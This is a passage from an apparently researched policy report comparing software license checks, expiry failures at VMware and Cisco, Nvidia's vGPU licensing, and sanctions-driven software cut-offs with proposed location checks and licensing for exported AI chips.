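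Winning such a case is only useful if the defendant has something to lose. Narwal advertises its vacuum cleaners in the United States, so it has a reason to care about an American judgment. A company formed in Shenzhen to buy smuggled chips might have no American business. Cadence also has something to lose in China, where one of the defendants brought two antitrust suits against Cadence's Shanghai subsidiaries. Cadence learned of the suits in November 2025.

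A software maker can also sue in China. According to newsletters from the Chinese firm Lifang Law (2026), the Zhejiang High People's Court treated long-term use of cracked software as copyright infringement, and the Supreme People's Court awarded the full 22.5 million yuan (about $3 million) that a plaintiff sought in another software case. These courts can help foreign software makers because Chinese law also protects copyright, but they would have no comparable reason to help enforce American export controls.

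### Copies that never report

Narwal told the court that the cracked software could be installed and used without an internet connection. Cadence could therefore count 200,000 uses only because the computers were online and nothing blocked the software's messages. A more careful company could have kept its engineers' computers offline or blocked the messages at its firewall, and Cadence might never have found out. The companies caught this way are probably the less careful ones, so the lawsuits can't be used to estimate how many others use cracked software.

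Users can also falsify what a program reports. In another lawsuit by Synopsys, the defendant had changed the hardware addresses of 11 computers to get around the license check, according to internetcases. Signed replies, like those in the ping method, would make chips harder to impersonate.

Missing reports would also be easier to detect from chips than from pirated software. Cadence does not know who has downloaded a pirated copy, so it cannot tell when one fails to report. With a registry like the one IAPS recommends, a regulator would notice when a chip stopped reporting and would know which buyer to ask about it.

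## License checks on data-center equipment: VMware, Cisco and Nvidia

Many data centers run products that lose functions without a valid license, including software that controls Nvidia's processors. These products are the closest existing parallel to a licensed AI chip, because their buyers are firms with expensive hardware that they rarely switch off. The license checks can fail when a server goes down, as always-online games did between 2010 and 2014. But in 2008 and again in 2023, equipment failed because a date had passed, even though every server was working.

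### The expiry date VMware left in its code

VMware makes hypervisors, which run virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) on a physical server, called the host. In late July 2008 it released Update 2 for its hypervisor ESX 3.5 and for a free version called ESXi. VMware had put an expiry date in the code so that customers would end up on the finished version of the update, but it forgot to switch the date off in that version.

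The license expired at midnight on August 12 by each host's own clock, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008). Virtual machines that were already running kept running. A machine shut down or suspended on Monday night would not start on Tuesday morning, according to Babcock's *VMware Issues Patch For Hypervisor Bug* (2008). Administrators also lost VMotion, which moves virtual machines between hosts. Ferguson's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* (2008) reports that running machines shut down too, but VMware's own notice, *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), lists only failures to start or move virtual machines.

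VMware suggested setting the host's clock to a date before August 12, but warned that this had serious side effects. Virtual machines often take the time from their host, so the wrong date could have broken databases, mail servers and login systems. In the notice, VMware also said it could not open a back door in the licensing within the hour, because the code had none. Chip designers would also have to choose whether to include a master override, which would help greatly in such an emergency but would be the first thing a smuggler looked for.

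The first patches came out that evening, less than a day after midnight in California. Customers in Sydney, where the date had changed 17 hours earlier, waited about a day and a half. VMware announced a complete replacement for the update early on August 14, in *Updated U2 releases out; letter from Paul; build numbers* (2008). Customers then had to install the repair on every host. Administrators normally use VMotion to move virtual machines off a host before patching it, but the fault had disabled VMotion, so some presumably had to shut down working machines.

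Nobody published a count of the customers affected. VMware had more than 120,000 customers, according to Datamation's *VMware May Be Hit Hard by Hypervisor Error*, but only those who had installed an update about two weeks old were exposed. Companies that test updates for a month before using them were not affected. That kind of caution would not protect customers from a forgotten expiry date in a chip's circuits, because every chip would have it from the day of sale.

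Paul Maritz, VMware's new chief executive, apologized twice. In September he wrote that VMware had removed all such "time-out" code from its enterprise products and would not put such code in licensed products again. The Register's *Maritz apologises to VMware customers again* (2008) noted that Microsoft was cutting the price of its rival hypervisor at the time. VMware's customers could switch to a competitor, as Microsoft's own customers could in June 2013.

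### Cisco's expired root certificate

Cisco's vEdge routers connect a company's branch offices to each other and take instructions from central controllers. A router joins the network by presenting a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to one device. The body that signs it has its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate. The controllers accept a router only if no certificate in the chain has expired.

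The certificates in the vEdge routers were due to expire in January 2038, but a root certificate above them expired at 6:57 a.m. UTC on May 9, 2023, according to Cisco's guide, *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired on May 9th 2023*. Cisco had acquired the routers when it bought Viptela in 2017, and most of Viptela's employees had since left. One of them told Futuriom for *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023) that the certificates higher in the chain have shorter lives and that somebody has to keep track of them.

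A router that was connected at the time kept carrying traffic until a timer ran out. Anything that made it identify itself again, such as a restart, a new policy or a brief loss of the link, could cut it off. A router that restarted after the deadline could no longer report its serial number. Cisco therefore told customers not to restart their routers, even though most people would try that first. Futuriom quoted a customer whose company had several sites down and several more that were "ticking time bombs".

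Cisco published repaired software within about two days. By May 11 it had released twelve patches, according to The CyberWire's *Cisco vEdge SD-WAN devices subject to bricking* (2023). Once customers had upgraded the controllers, routers that had not restarted reconnected on their own. Customers had to reach the others through a separate management connection or by visiting the site. They then set each router's clock back to May 5, waited a few minutes for it to recover its identity, reconnected it and corrected the clock. Cisco was still revising its advice on May 15, because some of the versions it had first recommended contained other faults.

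### Why a date can fail like a server

An expiry date shared by every copy of a product stops all customers at once, just as a license server outage does. Spare equipment does not help, because it fails at the same time. If a company kept ten ESX hosts so that nine could take over when one broke, all ten stopped starting virtual machines at the same minute. A shared expiry date also takes longer to fix than a server outage. Once Adobe fixed its login system in 2014, all its customers could log in again, but VMware and Cisco each had to write new software, which every customer had to install one machine at a time.

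The maker can know an expiry date years ahead, which is an advantage over relying on a server. Cisco had reason to watch for expiry dates because, according to Mattke (2023), *Cisco Viptela drops the ball*, ten-year certificates on its wireless equipment had run out in 2015 and cut off access points. Cisco later gave new equipment of that kind 20-year certificates, and from 2019 certificates lasting until 2099. In practice the 2099 certificates never expire, so they cannot cause this failure, but nobody can use their expiry to retire old equipment.

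A certificate built into the hardware may be impossible to replace. Cisco says it installs another identity certificate in some products during manufacturing and that nobody can change it afterward. Once that certificate expires, the device cannot join the same kind of network. Cisco's license checks also depend on certificates, and one of its field notices warns that retiring a single root certificate might disrupt Smart Licensing, its system for reporting and checking licenses.

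A location check for AI chips could break in the same way. If every chip of one model proved its identity through a certificate chain with the same root, they would all fail the check on the day that root expired. If the check disabled chips that failed, data centers in many countries would stop. If it only reported them, the regulator would get an alarm for every chip and could not pick out the few that someone had moved. Petrie's license design is less vulnerable because the chip contains no date, but the systems that deliver the licenses would still use ordinary certificates that somebody would have to renew.

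### How Nvidia licenses shared processors

Nvidia already restricts some uses of its data-center processors by license. Its virtual GPU software divides one processor among several virtual machines, and each machine obtains a license over the network when it starts. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine without a license works at full capability at first and then loses performance in steps:

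| Time since start without a license | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 minutes | None |
| After 20 minutes | Display limited to 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down |
| After 24 hours | Display limited to 3 frames per second; CUDA stops working |

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for general computing on its processors, including AI, so an AI program without a license would stop after a day. Because the restrictions tighten in steps, an administrator has time to notice a slow machine and repair the connection before work stops. The count starts over whenever the virtual machine restarts. In Petrie's design, a restart instead cancels whatever permission the chip had left.

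The lock covers a software product, not the chip. Ordinary AI computing on an undivided processor needs no such license. Nvidia enforces some other arrangements only through the contract, and its software then reports the product as licensed even when nobody has obtained a license. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is a separate product.

Customers can choose who runs the license server. Nvidia hosts one version itself, which spares customers the maintenance, as Denneman (2023) points out in *vSphere ML Accelerator Spectrum Deep Dive*. The other version runs in the customer's own data center and has no connection to Nvidia. An administrator downloads a license file from Nvidia's website and loads it by hand. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine of these servers, so that another takes over if one fails. A customer willing to run the machines can therefore protect itself against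 the shared failures that hit Ubisoft's and Blizzard's players.

Published figures for the length of a lease differ. Luk (2021), an administrator working with Nvidia's older license server, gives the default as one day, and chose not to shorten it to an hour in case the server failed. Nvidia explains in a support note that when virtual machines crash or lose power without returning their licenses, the server holds those licenses for seven days, so a company that constantly creates and destroys test machines can run out. Nvidia's remedy is a shorter lease, which frees licenses sooner but gives machines less protection against an outage of the license server. Chip licenses of Petrie's type would avoid this tradeoff because each belongs to one chip and doesn't need to be freed for another.

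Honest customers also lose their licenses for more ordinary reasons. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* lists firewalls that block the license server and license servers too old for the newest software. Some customers who took out a lease on the last day of a subscription could not renew the lease, even though Nvidia expected it to carry over to the next subscription. A chip-licensing authority would need support staff to distinguish such cases from smuggling.

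A machine cannot get an Nvidia license if its clock and the license server's differ by more than ten minutes, according to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. The rule stops users from setting a clock back to keep using an expired license, but it also blocks machines that fail to adjust for daylight saving time. Nvidia classes this as "Not a bug". During their own failures, VMware and Cisco both told customers to turn clocks back, which a strict check of this kind would have prevented.

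Nvidia has greatly lengthened one of its intervals. Each virtual machine needs a small file, called a client configuration token, that gives the location of its license server. According to Nvidia's FAQ, these files lasted 30 days in the first release of the current system and six months in the next, and have lasted 12 years since then. A short lease already limits what anyone can do with the file, so making the file expire quickly adds little except more chances to fail. VMware tells its customers that an invalid or expired file can still leave a new AI virtual machine running without a license.

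In May 2026 Nvidia made Omniverse, its software for building 3D simulations, free to use and told customers in *License Server Overview (Legacy)* that they no longer needed the license server. Companies still pay for support. A software maker can drop a license check if it can earn money from its product another way, but an export regulator has no similar reason to stop checking.

### VMware's 180-day reports

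Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, and under its ownership VMware's software again has a date after which virtual machines will not start. VMware Cloud Foundation 9, a package for running a company's own data centers, came out in 2025 and abolished the 25-character license keys that a customer could type in once. Broadcom's *Licensing workflow for vSphere 9.x and VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0* explains that licensing now goes through a central management program, VCF Operations.

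VMware customers must report their usage and update their licenses at least once every 180 days. If they are online, the software reports usage daily, but they must still update their licenses by the deadline, which VMware says takes one click. If they miss it, Broadcom treats the licenses as expired, the hosts disconnect from the central management console, and nobody can start new workloads. VMware says that existing workloads keep running and that the usage file contains no personal or customer data.

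This is a reporting check that becomes a disabling check when the reports stop. The symptoms are close to those of August 2008, but this time the company intends them and warns customers beforehand. The Chip Security Act would not directly require this, but a regulator that received no reports from a buyer would probably want some consequence. VMware's approach is milder than a full shutdown because it stops growth but lets existing work continue. That would make it a weak restraint on AI training, where a single job can run for months.

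The timing is also safer than in 2008, because each customer's 180 days run from its own last update, so customers do not all reach the deadline together. If every customer waited until its last possible day, and those days were spread evenly, a week-long failure of Broadcom's website would cause about 4% of customers to miss their deadlines. Anyone who had renewed a week early would be unaffected.

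The rolling deadline confuses people. A contract may run until 2028 while the management program shows an expiry date in 2026, and Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* explains that this is normal. Another support article, *License shows expired status despite valid subscription*, covers customers who have paid but missed the update. A timer that appeared beside permanently purchased games caused similar confusion among Sony's customers in 2026.

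Licenses can also expire while VCF Operations is down. The hosts can't get new licenses without it, and it normally runs on one of those hosts. Broadcom suggests installing a fresh host, which works for 60 days in trial mode, and running a new copy of the licensing program there. A check-in scheme for AI chips would need to plan for this, for example by making sure that the computers that fetch licenses never depend on licensed chips.

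### Sites without internet access

Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, and each vendor has had to accommodate them. Nvidia offers the customer-run license server and, for isolated machines, a license file stored on the machine. Cisco lets customers run a license server on their own premises or export usage reports and import Cisco's acknowledgments as files.

VMware customers with isolated systems download a file from VCF Operations, upload it to Broadcom's website and bring back a license file at least once every 180 days. Lam (2025), who blogs about VMware's products, expected many customers to choose this mode and published a way to automate the steps. Broadcom tells connected customers to exchange the files by hand if the automatic update fails (*VCF Operations Business Console License Sync Failure*).

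Shorter licenses require more renewal work but let the vendor cut a customer off sooner. The table assumes that a site uses its equipment for five years and that the vendor refuses further renewals just after granting one. The seven-day chip license is only an illustration.

| License | Renewals by hand in five years | Longest use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's customer-run server, three-year file | 1 | 3 years |
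| VMware Cloud Foundation 9, 180-day file | 10 | 180 days, after which existing work continues |
| Chip license lasting seven days | 260 | 7 days |

Nvidia's three-year limit applies only if the customer has paid for that long. An isolated site could manage one renewal or even ten, but 260 would mean carrying in a file by hand every week. Someone would eventually forget, and a holiday or a snowstorm could delay a file long enough to stop a data center. An authority could reduce the risk by overlapping the licenses, so that each new one arrived several days before the old one ran out.

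Some customers object to connecting machines with each other, even inside one building. In March 2026 a reader asked Lam how to license a host that holds only backups (Lam 2026). The customer wanted it cut off from as many other systems as possible, so that an intruder who took over the main network could not reach the copies. Lam replied that such a host must now connect to the central management programs that provide its license, which means opening a path to the machine the customer wanted to isolate. Petrie's hand-carried licenses would avoid this conflict.

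### Imitation license servers and the signing key

A license server that customers run themselves is easier to imitate than one the seller runs. Pirates and hobbyists have built substitutes for Nvidia's customer-run server and for Microsoft's Key Management Service, which large organizations use to activate Windows and Office. Microsoft's customers had asked for a service that worked inside their own networks, where the substitutes also work.

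License checks are vulnerable when a customer's server can issue valid licenses without contacting the seller, because everything needed to issue them is then on a machine the customer controls. The customer also controls the settings that tell each computer which server to ask, so a dishonest user can study the real server and build one that gives the same answers. Signatures stop this only if the user can neither reach the signing key nor change the software that checks them. Nvidia limited the customer-run server's files to three years, a change it calls a security enhancement, so a copied file no longer works forever.

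In Petrie's design, a customer could run a server that relayed the chips' requests and the authority's answers, but only the authority could create a license. The server could not keep the customer's chips running through a long outage at the authority, because nobody can store licenses for random numbers that the chips have not yet produced.

An authority could better protect customers against outages by placing a signing key in their data center, inside sealed hardware that would issue only a fixed number of licenses. The data center could then restart its chips during an outage without waiting for anyone abroad. Because attackers would target this hardware, the authority would need a different key for each customer and would have to build that key into the chips before selling them. The buyers it trusted least would probably get no sealed hardware and the shortest licenses, so their chips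 would be the first to stop if the authority's own servers failed.

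## Software suppliers that cut off foreign customers: Venezuela, Russia, India and the International Criminal Court

A license server can also lock out a customer when it is working perfectly, if someone decides that the customer may no longer use the product. Game players hardly faced this risk, because Ubisoft and Sony had no reason to turn away people who paid, and governments did not care who played their games. Sanctions have made it a real risk for buyers of professional software. Since 2019, American suppliers have cut off customers in several countries or announced that they would.

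How much a supplier can take away depends on where the product runs and whether it has to check in. A supplier that hosts an email account on its own servers can close it in minutes, and the customer may lose access to the data too. If a program runs on the customer's computer but checks in, the supplier can refuse to renew its permission, and the program stops when the current permission runs out. A customer with a permanent copy that never checks in loses only updates, support and the chance to buy more. Only the refused renewal resembles cutting off a licensed AI chip, though news reports often treat all three cases as the same thing.

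### Adobe and Venezuela

In early October 2019 Adobe told its users in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts at the end of the month to comply with a US executive order. The ban covered both free and paid products. Adobe also said the order prevented it from giving refunds, according to Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019).

The order did not clearly require any of this. Executive Order 13884, issued on August 5, 2019, forbade Americans to deal with the government of Venezuela or its property without a license from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela*, by the law firm Akin Gump, described the order as "not a full embargo" but warned that companies could get into trouble for giving the government "material support". Adobe read the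 order as prohibiting almost all business with anyone in the country. It may have had no good way to tell a freelancer from a ministry employee paying with a personal card, and a fine for serving the wrong customer would have cost far more than the $50 a month it stood to lose by cutting one off.

By October 9 Adobe had softened its position, promising refunds to customers who had bought from it directly and exempting Behance, its website where designers show their work (statement in PetaPixel 2019). At the end of the month it announced that the US government had granted it a license to stay (Tom's Hardware, *Adobe Will Stay in Venezuela After All*). Adobe gave subscribers 90 free days and promised that anyone who had lost access would get it back within a week.

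Adobe planned to delete files stored on its servers after October 28, which gave users about three weeks to download them. The programs on users' own computers depended on a monthly license check. Under Adobe's offline limits, an annual subscriber whose computer checked in on October 28 could presumably have kept working until early March 2020. Someone with a permanent copy of Creative Suite 6 would have kept everything already installed. The US order could affect installed programs in Venezuela because Adobe had moved to subscriptions.

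PetaPixel pointed out that the ban would have left Venezuelans with no legal way to use Adobe's programs. Cracked copies were easy to find, so many users would probably have kept using the programs without paying.

### Russia from 2022

Within about two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Oracle, SAP, Microsoft and Adobe had announced that they would stop selling in Russia. Adobe also closed the accounts of media outlets controlled by the Russian state. The end of new sales changed little at first for most existing customers. A Russian factory that had bought permanent licenses could keep using them. A firm with a subscription had to worry about whether it could renew and how it would pay once Visa and Mastercard had also left.

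The cut-off of cloud services came much later and had a different legal basis. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and Russian companies. Microsoft then warned corporate customers in Russia that they would lose access to many of its cloud products in March 2024. They had had two years to prepare, unlike the customers affected in Venezuela and in the later Indian case.

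In March 2022, Russia's economy ministry drew up a plan that included lifting liability for unlicensed use of software from countries that had joined the sanctions. The measures the government adopted that month were narrower. One decree set compensation at zero for patent holders from "unfriendly" countries when the state authorizes the use of their inventions. It did not legalize pirated software, because copyright, not patent law, protects a program's code. In practice that protection may have mattered little, since a foreign software company that had left Russia was not well placed to sue in Russian courts.

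A government can remove the penalty for cracking a program, but only some products can be cracked. A Russian engineer could keep using a design program after somebody disabled its license check. No law could restore a Microsoft cloud service, because it ran on Microsoft's computers. Petrie's chips would be an intermediate case. They would be in Russia, within reach of anyone allowed to attack them, but no Russian decree could produce a valid signature.

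Russia also set out to replace foreign software. A presidential decree of March 30, 2022 barred most state-controlled buyers from purchasing foreign software for the most important parts of the country's critical infrastructure without permission, and barred state bodies from using it there at all from January 1, 2025. A government with a strong motive and a large software industry therefore allowed itself 33 months to make the change, though the decree is not evidence that anybody met the deadline.

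### Nayara Energy, July 2025

The Russian company Rosneft owns part of Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days.

On July 28 Nayara announced that it was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Nayara said that Microsoft was restricting access to Nayara's own data and tools even though Nayara held "fully paid-up licences" (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for communications in the meantime, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

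Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. In WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), the company blames "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the European rules. EU sanctions bind companies based in the EU and business done there. They do not directly bind an Indian company dealing with an American company's Indian subsidiary, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe and may not have wanted to test how far the sanctions reached.

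The Delhi court never ruled on the dispute. On July 28 the judge, Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav, called on Microsoft to respond (Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft restored all services, including email and its Teams messaging program, just before the hearing on July 30, as The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) reports. Nayara then withdrew the case, with permission to return to court if Microsoft cut it off again (Yadav (2025), in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*). A week later Nayara said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favor, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated this in its headline. That overstates the result, since the court only let Nayara withdraw. The timing does suggest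 that the lawsuit led Microsoft to restore service sooner.

The refinery kept running during the suspension. Nayara cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Microsoft had suspended hosted services that the office staff needed, but the refining equipment apparently didn't depend on them.

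A refused license renewal would probably have done less harm than this cutoff in the same period, because Microsoft 365's desktop programs work for up to 30 days without connecting, and only 12 days passed between the sanctions and the restoration of service. By contrast, if Nayara had run its own AI data center on seven-day licenses and the authority had refused to renew them on the day of the sanctions, the chips would have stopped by July 25, three days before Nayara announced its lawsuit.

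Nayara could also put pressure on Microsoft because Microsoft has a subsidiary and many customers in India. An Indian judge would have much less power over a US government office that refused to sign a license, so whether a foreign buyer had any legal remedy might depend on whether a company or a state issued the licenses.

### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offenses. The United States is not a member. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order authorizing sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and their allies. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to OFAC's regulations, the order declared an emergency on the grounds that such investigations threaten national security.

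In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have gone on serving the court's other staff while one account was closed. Smith did not say in his reply who had closed it.

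British members of Parliament asked about this on February 10, 2026. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told them that the disconnection was "the ICC's decision to terminate", and compared the court's control over its users to Parliament's control over its own email accounts (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Microsoft later apologized to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. Microsoft now says that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and that it never stopped serving the court. The correction doesn't settle who disabled the account, but it makes it hard to rely on the claim that the court acted alone.

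Microsoft's servers hosted the account, so no license check was involved. The case shows that a cut-off can affect one person while the rest of the organization keeps its service. It also shows that outsiders may be unable to find out, even a year later, whether it was the supplier or the customer that carried out a government's wishes. A chip-licensing authority could avoid that dispute by publishing each refusal and the reason for it, though it might not want to reveal to smugglers what it knew.

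### Sanctions on the whole court

The United States sanctioned more of the court's judges and officials over the following months. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* quotes Benjamin Thorne of the University of Reading, who studies the court's use of technology, as saying that sanctions on the entire institution would "bring things to a halt". It also reports that the prosecutor's office kept and analyzed evidence in cloud systems from American companies, including one under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. If those companies had closed the accounts, investigators could have lost their evidence as well as their tools. The court's staff were already making backup copies.

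On October 9, 2026 the State Department sanctioned the whole court, and the Treasury issued four exemptions at the same time, listed in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). One covers ordinary operations until April 7, 2027. A separate one allows telecommunications, cloud services and support for business software, as the law firm Steptoe explains in Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The Associated Press reported that day that the court was cut off from American technology companies, which had six months to wind down their business with it (Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*), but the six-month limit belongs to the exemption for ordinary operations.

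The software exemption has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) ("Media: ICC can continue working with US IT companies despite sanctions"), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a Dutch newspaper's report. Sputnik wrongly describes the exemption as a private arrangement by Washington, but the Treasury published it on the day of the sanctions. The State Department told the newspaper that sanctions often contain exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

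The most complete cut-off that the United States had threatened did not end the court's access to its software. One likely reason is that American companies would have lost the business. However, the Treasury can withdraw an exemption at any time, so the court's suppliers now depend on its permission, as Adobe did in Venezuela. In both cases a government license decided whether the software kept running, with no change to the software itself.

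### Suppliers that left early

Companies have sometimes gone further than the sanctions required, which lawyers call overcompliance, because the penalties are heavy. Breaking the sanctions on the court's staff can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Justice Info, and the rules use broad terms such as "material support". A supplier may therefore lose far more by staying too long than the one customer it loses by leaving too early.

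Buying from a European company did not protect the court from being cut off. ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026, before the United States had sanctioned the court itself, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) ("America strikes at Europe: IT companies cut ties with the International Criminal Court"). Even a Dutch company may need American banks, parts or customers.

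The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU names. The EU had not applied it to sanctions on the court when the October sanctions came. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute the "nuclear option", though the Netherlands had discussed with the European Commission how to put it into force quickly. Under the statute, a company like ProcoliX would break European law if it stopped serving the court and risk American penalties if it continued. The Dutch government has also talked directly to the court's suppliers to try to persuade them not to do more than the sanctions require.

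A chip maker would probably behave like these suppliers. Suppose a US company had to refuse licenses to any data center linked to a sanctioned owner, and found that one customer was 30% owned by a firm with an unclear connection to the Chinese army. The company could be prosecuted for renewing the license, but would lose only one customer by refusing. Clear rules on ownership, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes, would help legitimate buyers more than a longer grace period.

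### How the court changed its software

The court began replacing its American software rather than relying on exemptions. On October 31, 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package of open-source programs for email, documents and video calls. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* linked the decision to the sanctions and to Khan's lost account. The move covered about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025).

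By September 2026 the International Criminal Court was using openDesk instead of Microsoft's software, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) ("ICC prepares for more US sanctions, stopped using Microsoft"). The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, said the court was building a "buffer". It had arranged emergency solutions for banking and health insurance and paid its staff months in advance. Three of its judges were suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

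The court's purchasing notices show that the change was incomplete. In May 2026 it was looking for a supplier of Adobe products (ICC's *EOI 134681 Adobe Products* (2026)). At the end of August it wanted to renew an add-on for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, which the court runs on its own servers (ICC's *Nintex for SharePoint on Premise Subscription Edition (renewal)* (2026)). Replacing an office package evidently took less time than replacing the systems that staff had built around SharePoint. Software on the court's own servers is also less urgent to replace than a hosted service.

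In September the court went further and decided to give up every system owned by a company under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) ("No more America: the International Criminal Court is giving up US IT services completely"). Another of its notices, *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026), shows that by then it was buying support for SUSE and Ubuntu, versions of the Linux operating system maintained by European companies, and for Postgres, an open-source database. These programs run without a supplier's permission, and if a supplier left, the court could hire another.

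### What governments have changed

The German government had set up ZenDiS, the company that develops openDesk, in 2022 to reduce public offices' dependence on foreign software. A ZenDiS spokesperson told DW that all data stored in American databases was potentially at risk. TechSpot reports that ZenDiS is working with French authorities on an alternative to Google Docs, and that it announced a European consortium for shared digital infrastructure the day before the court confirmed its change. The court could move to openDesk within a year partly because Germany had already been funding the software for three years.

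Britain has responded mostly with questions. When a member of Parliament asked in June 2025 how the government would stop foreign suppliers from withdrawing software from public bodies, the answer began with Microsoft's denial that it had done so (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)). In February 2026 Milward reassured the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft had promised in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts, and had set up extra oversight of its European business that Britain could join.

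He also mentioned Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on equipment in the customer's own building and can do some tasks while disconnected "over a period of time". This is in effect a grace period, and a buyer worried about sanctions would need to know how long it lasts and what stops working when it ends. The promised legal defense would help only after a cutoff. Nayara's case moved unusually fast, and the company still spent days without its email.

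## Nvidia's chips: China's objection in 2025 and compulsory tracking in 2026

On July 31, 2025, in the same week that Microsoft restored Nayara's services, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether anyone abroad could track or switch off the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China within the limits of US export rules. Nvidia denied that anyone could. Sixteen months later, Nvidia announced that many of its foreign customers would have to run software that helps verify where its chips are. Nvidia had introduced this software as optional. It cannot turn a chip off.

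### The summons over the H20

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gave its reasons in a short statement. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, Nvidia's chips had been "exposed for having serious security issues". It added that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, was more careful in English, writing only that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". The regulator did not name the experts or describe a flaw in the H20.

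The experts may have been those in a May 2025 Reuters report. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent specialists agreed. Foster was also planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper license. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) links the summons to Foster's proposal and to President Trump's AI Action Plan, released the week before, which recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips.

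The regulator was therefore right that American politicians wanted these functions. But Foster was describing features, such as a chip's ability to sign messages with a secret key, that Nvidia could use to build a tracking system, not a tracking system already operating in the H20.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). A week later it went further, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

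Chinese officials soon began to discourage purchases. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

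The policy then became less consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in. Two weeks later it reported that officials had approved a first batch. By December 2026 Congress was moving to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, so Chinese buyers could lose access to those regardless of their own government's advice.

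### Why China objected

The fear of a remote shutdown was reasonable, since Microsoft had just cut off Nayara and an American lawmaker was publicly proposing chips that would not start without permission. But fear of hidden functions does not easily explain why Chinese officials later let in some H200s. The H200 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a hidden function in one would probably be in the other.

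A wish to help Chinese chip makers explains more of China's actions. It accounts for the advice against a second Nvidia chip, about which the regulator had made no specific accusation, and for the rule on state-funded data centers, which covered every foreign brand. It also fits the H200 approvals if Chinese makers could not yet supply enough powerful chips. However, general distrust of American technology might have been enough for the government to keep foreign chips out of state-funded data centers.

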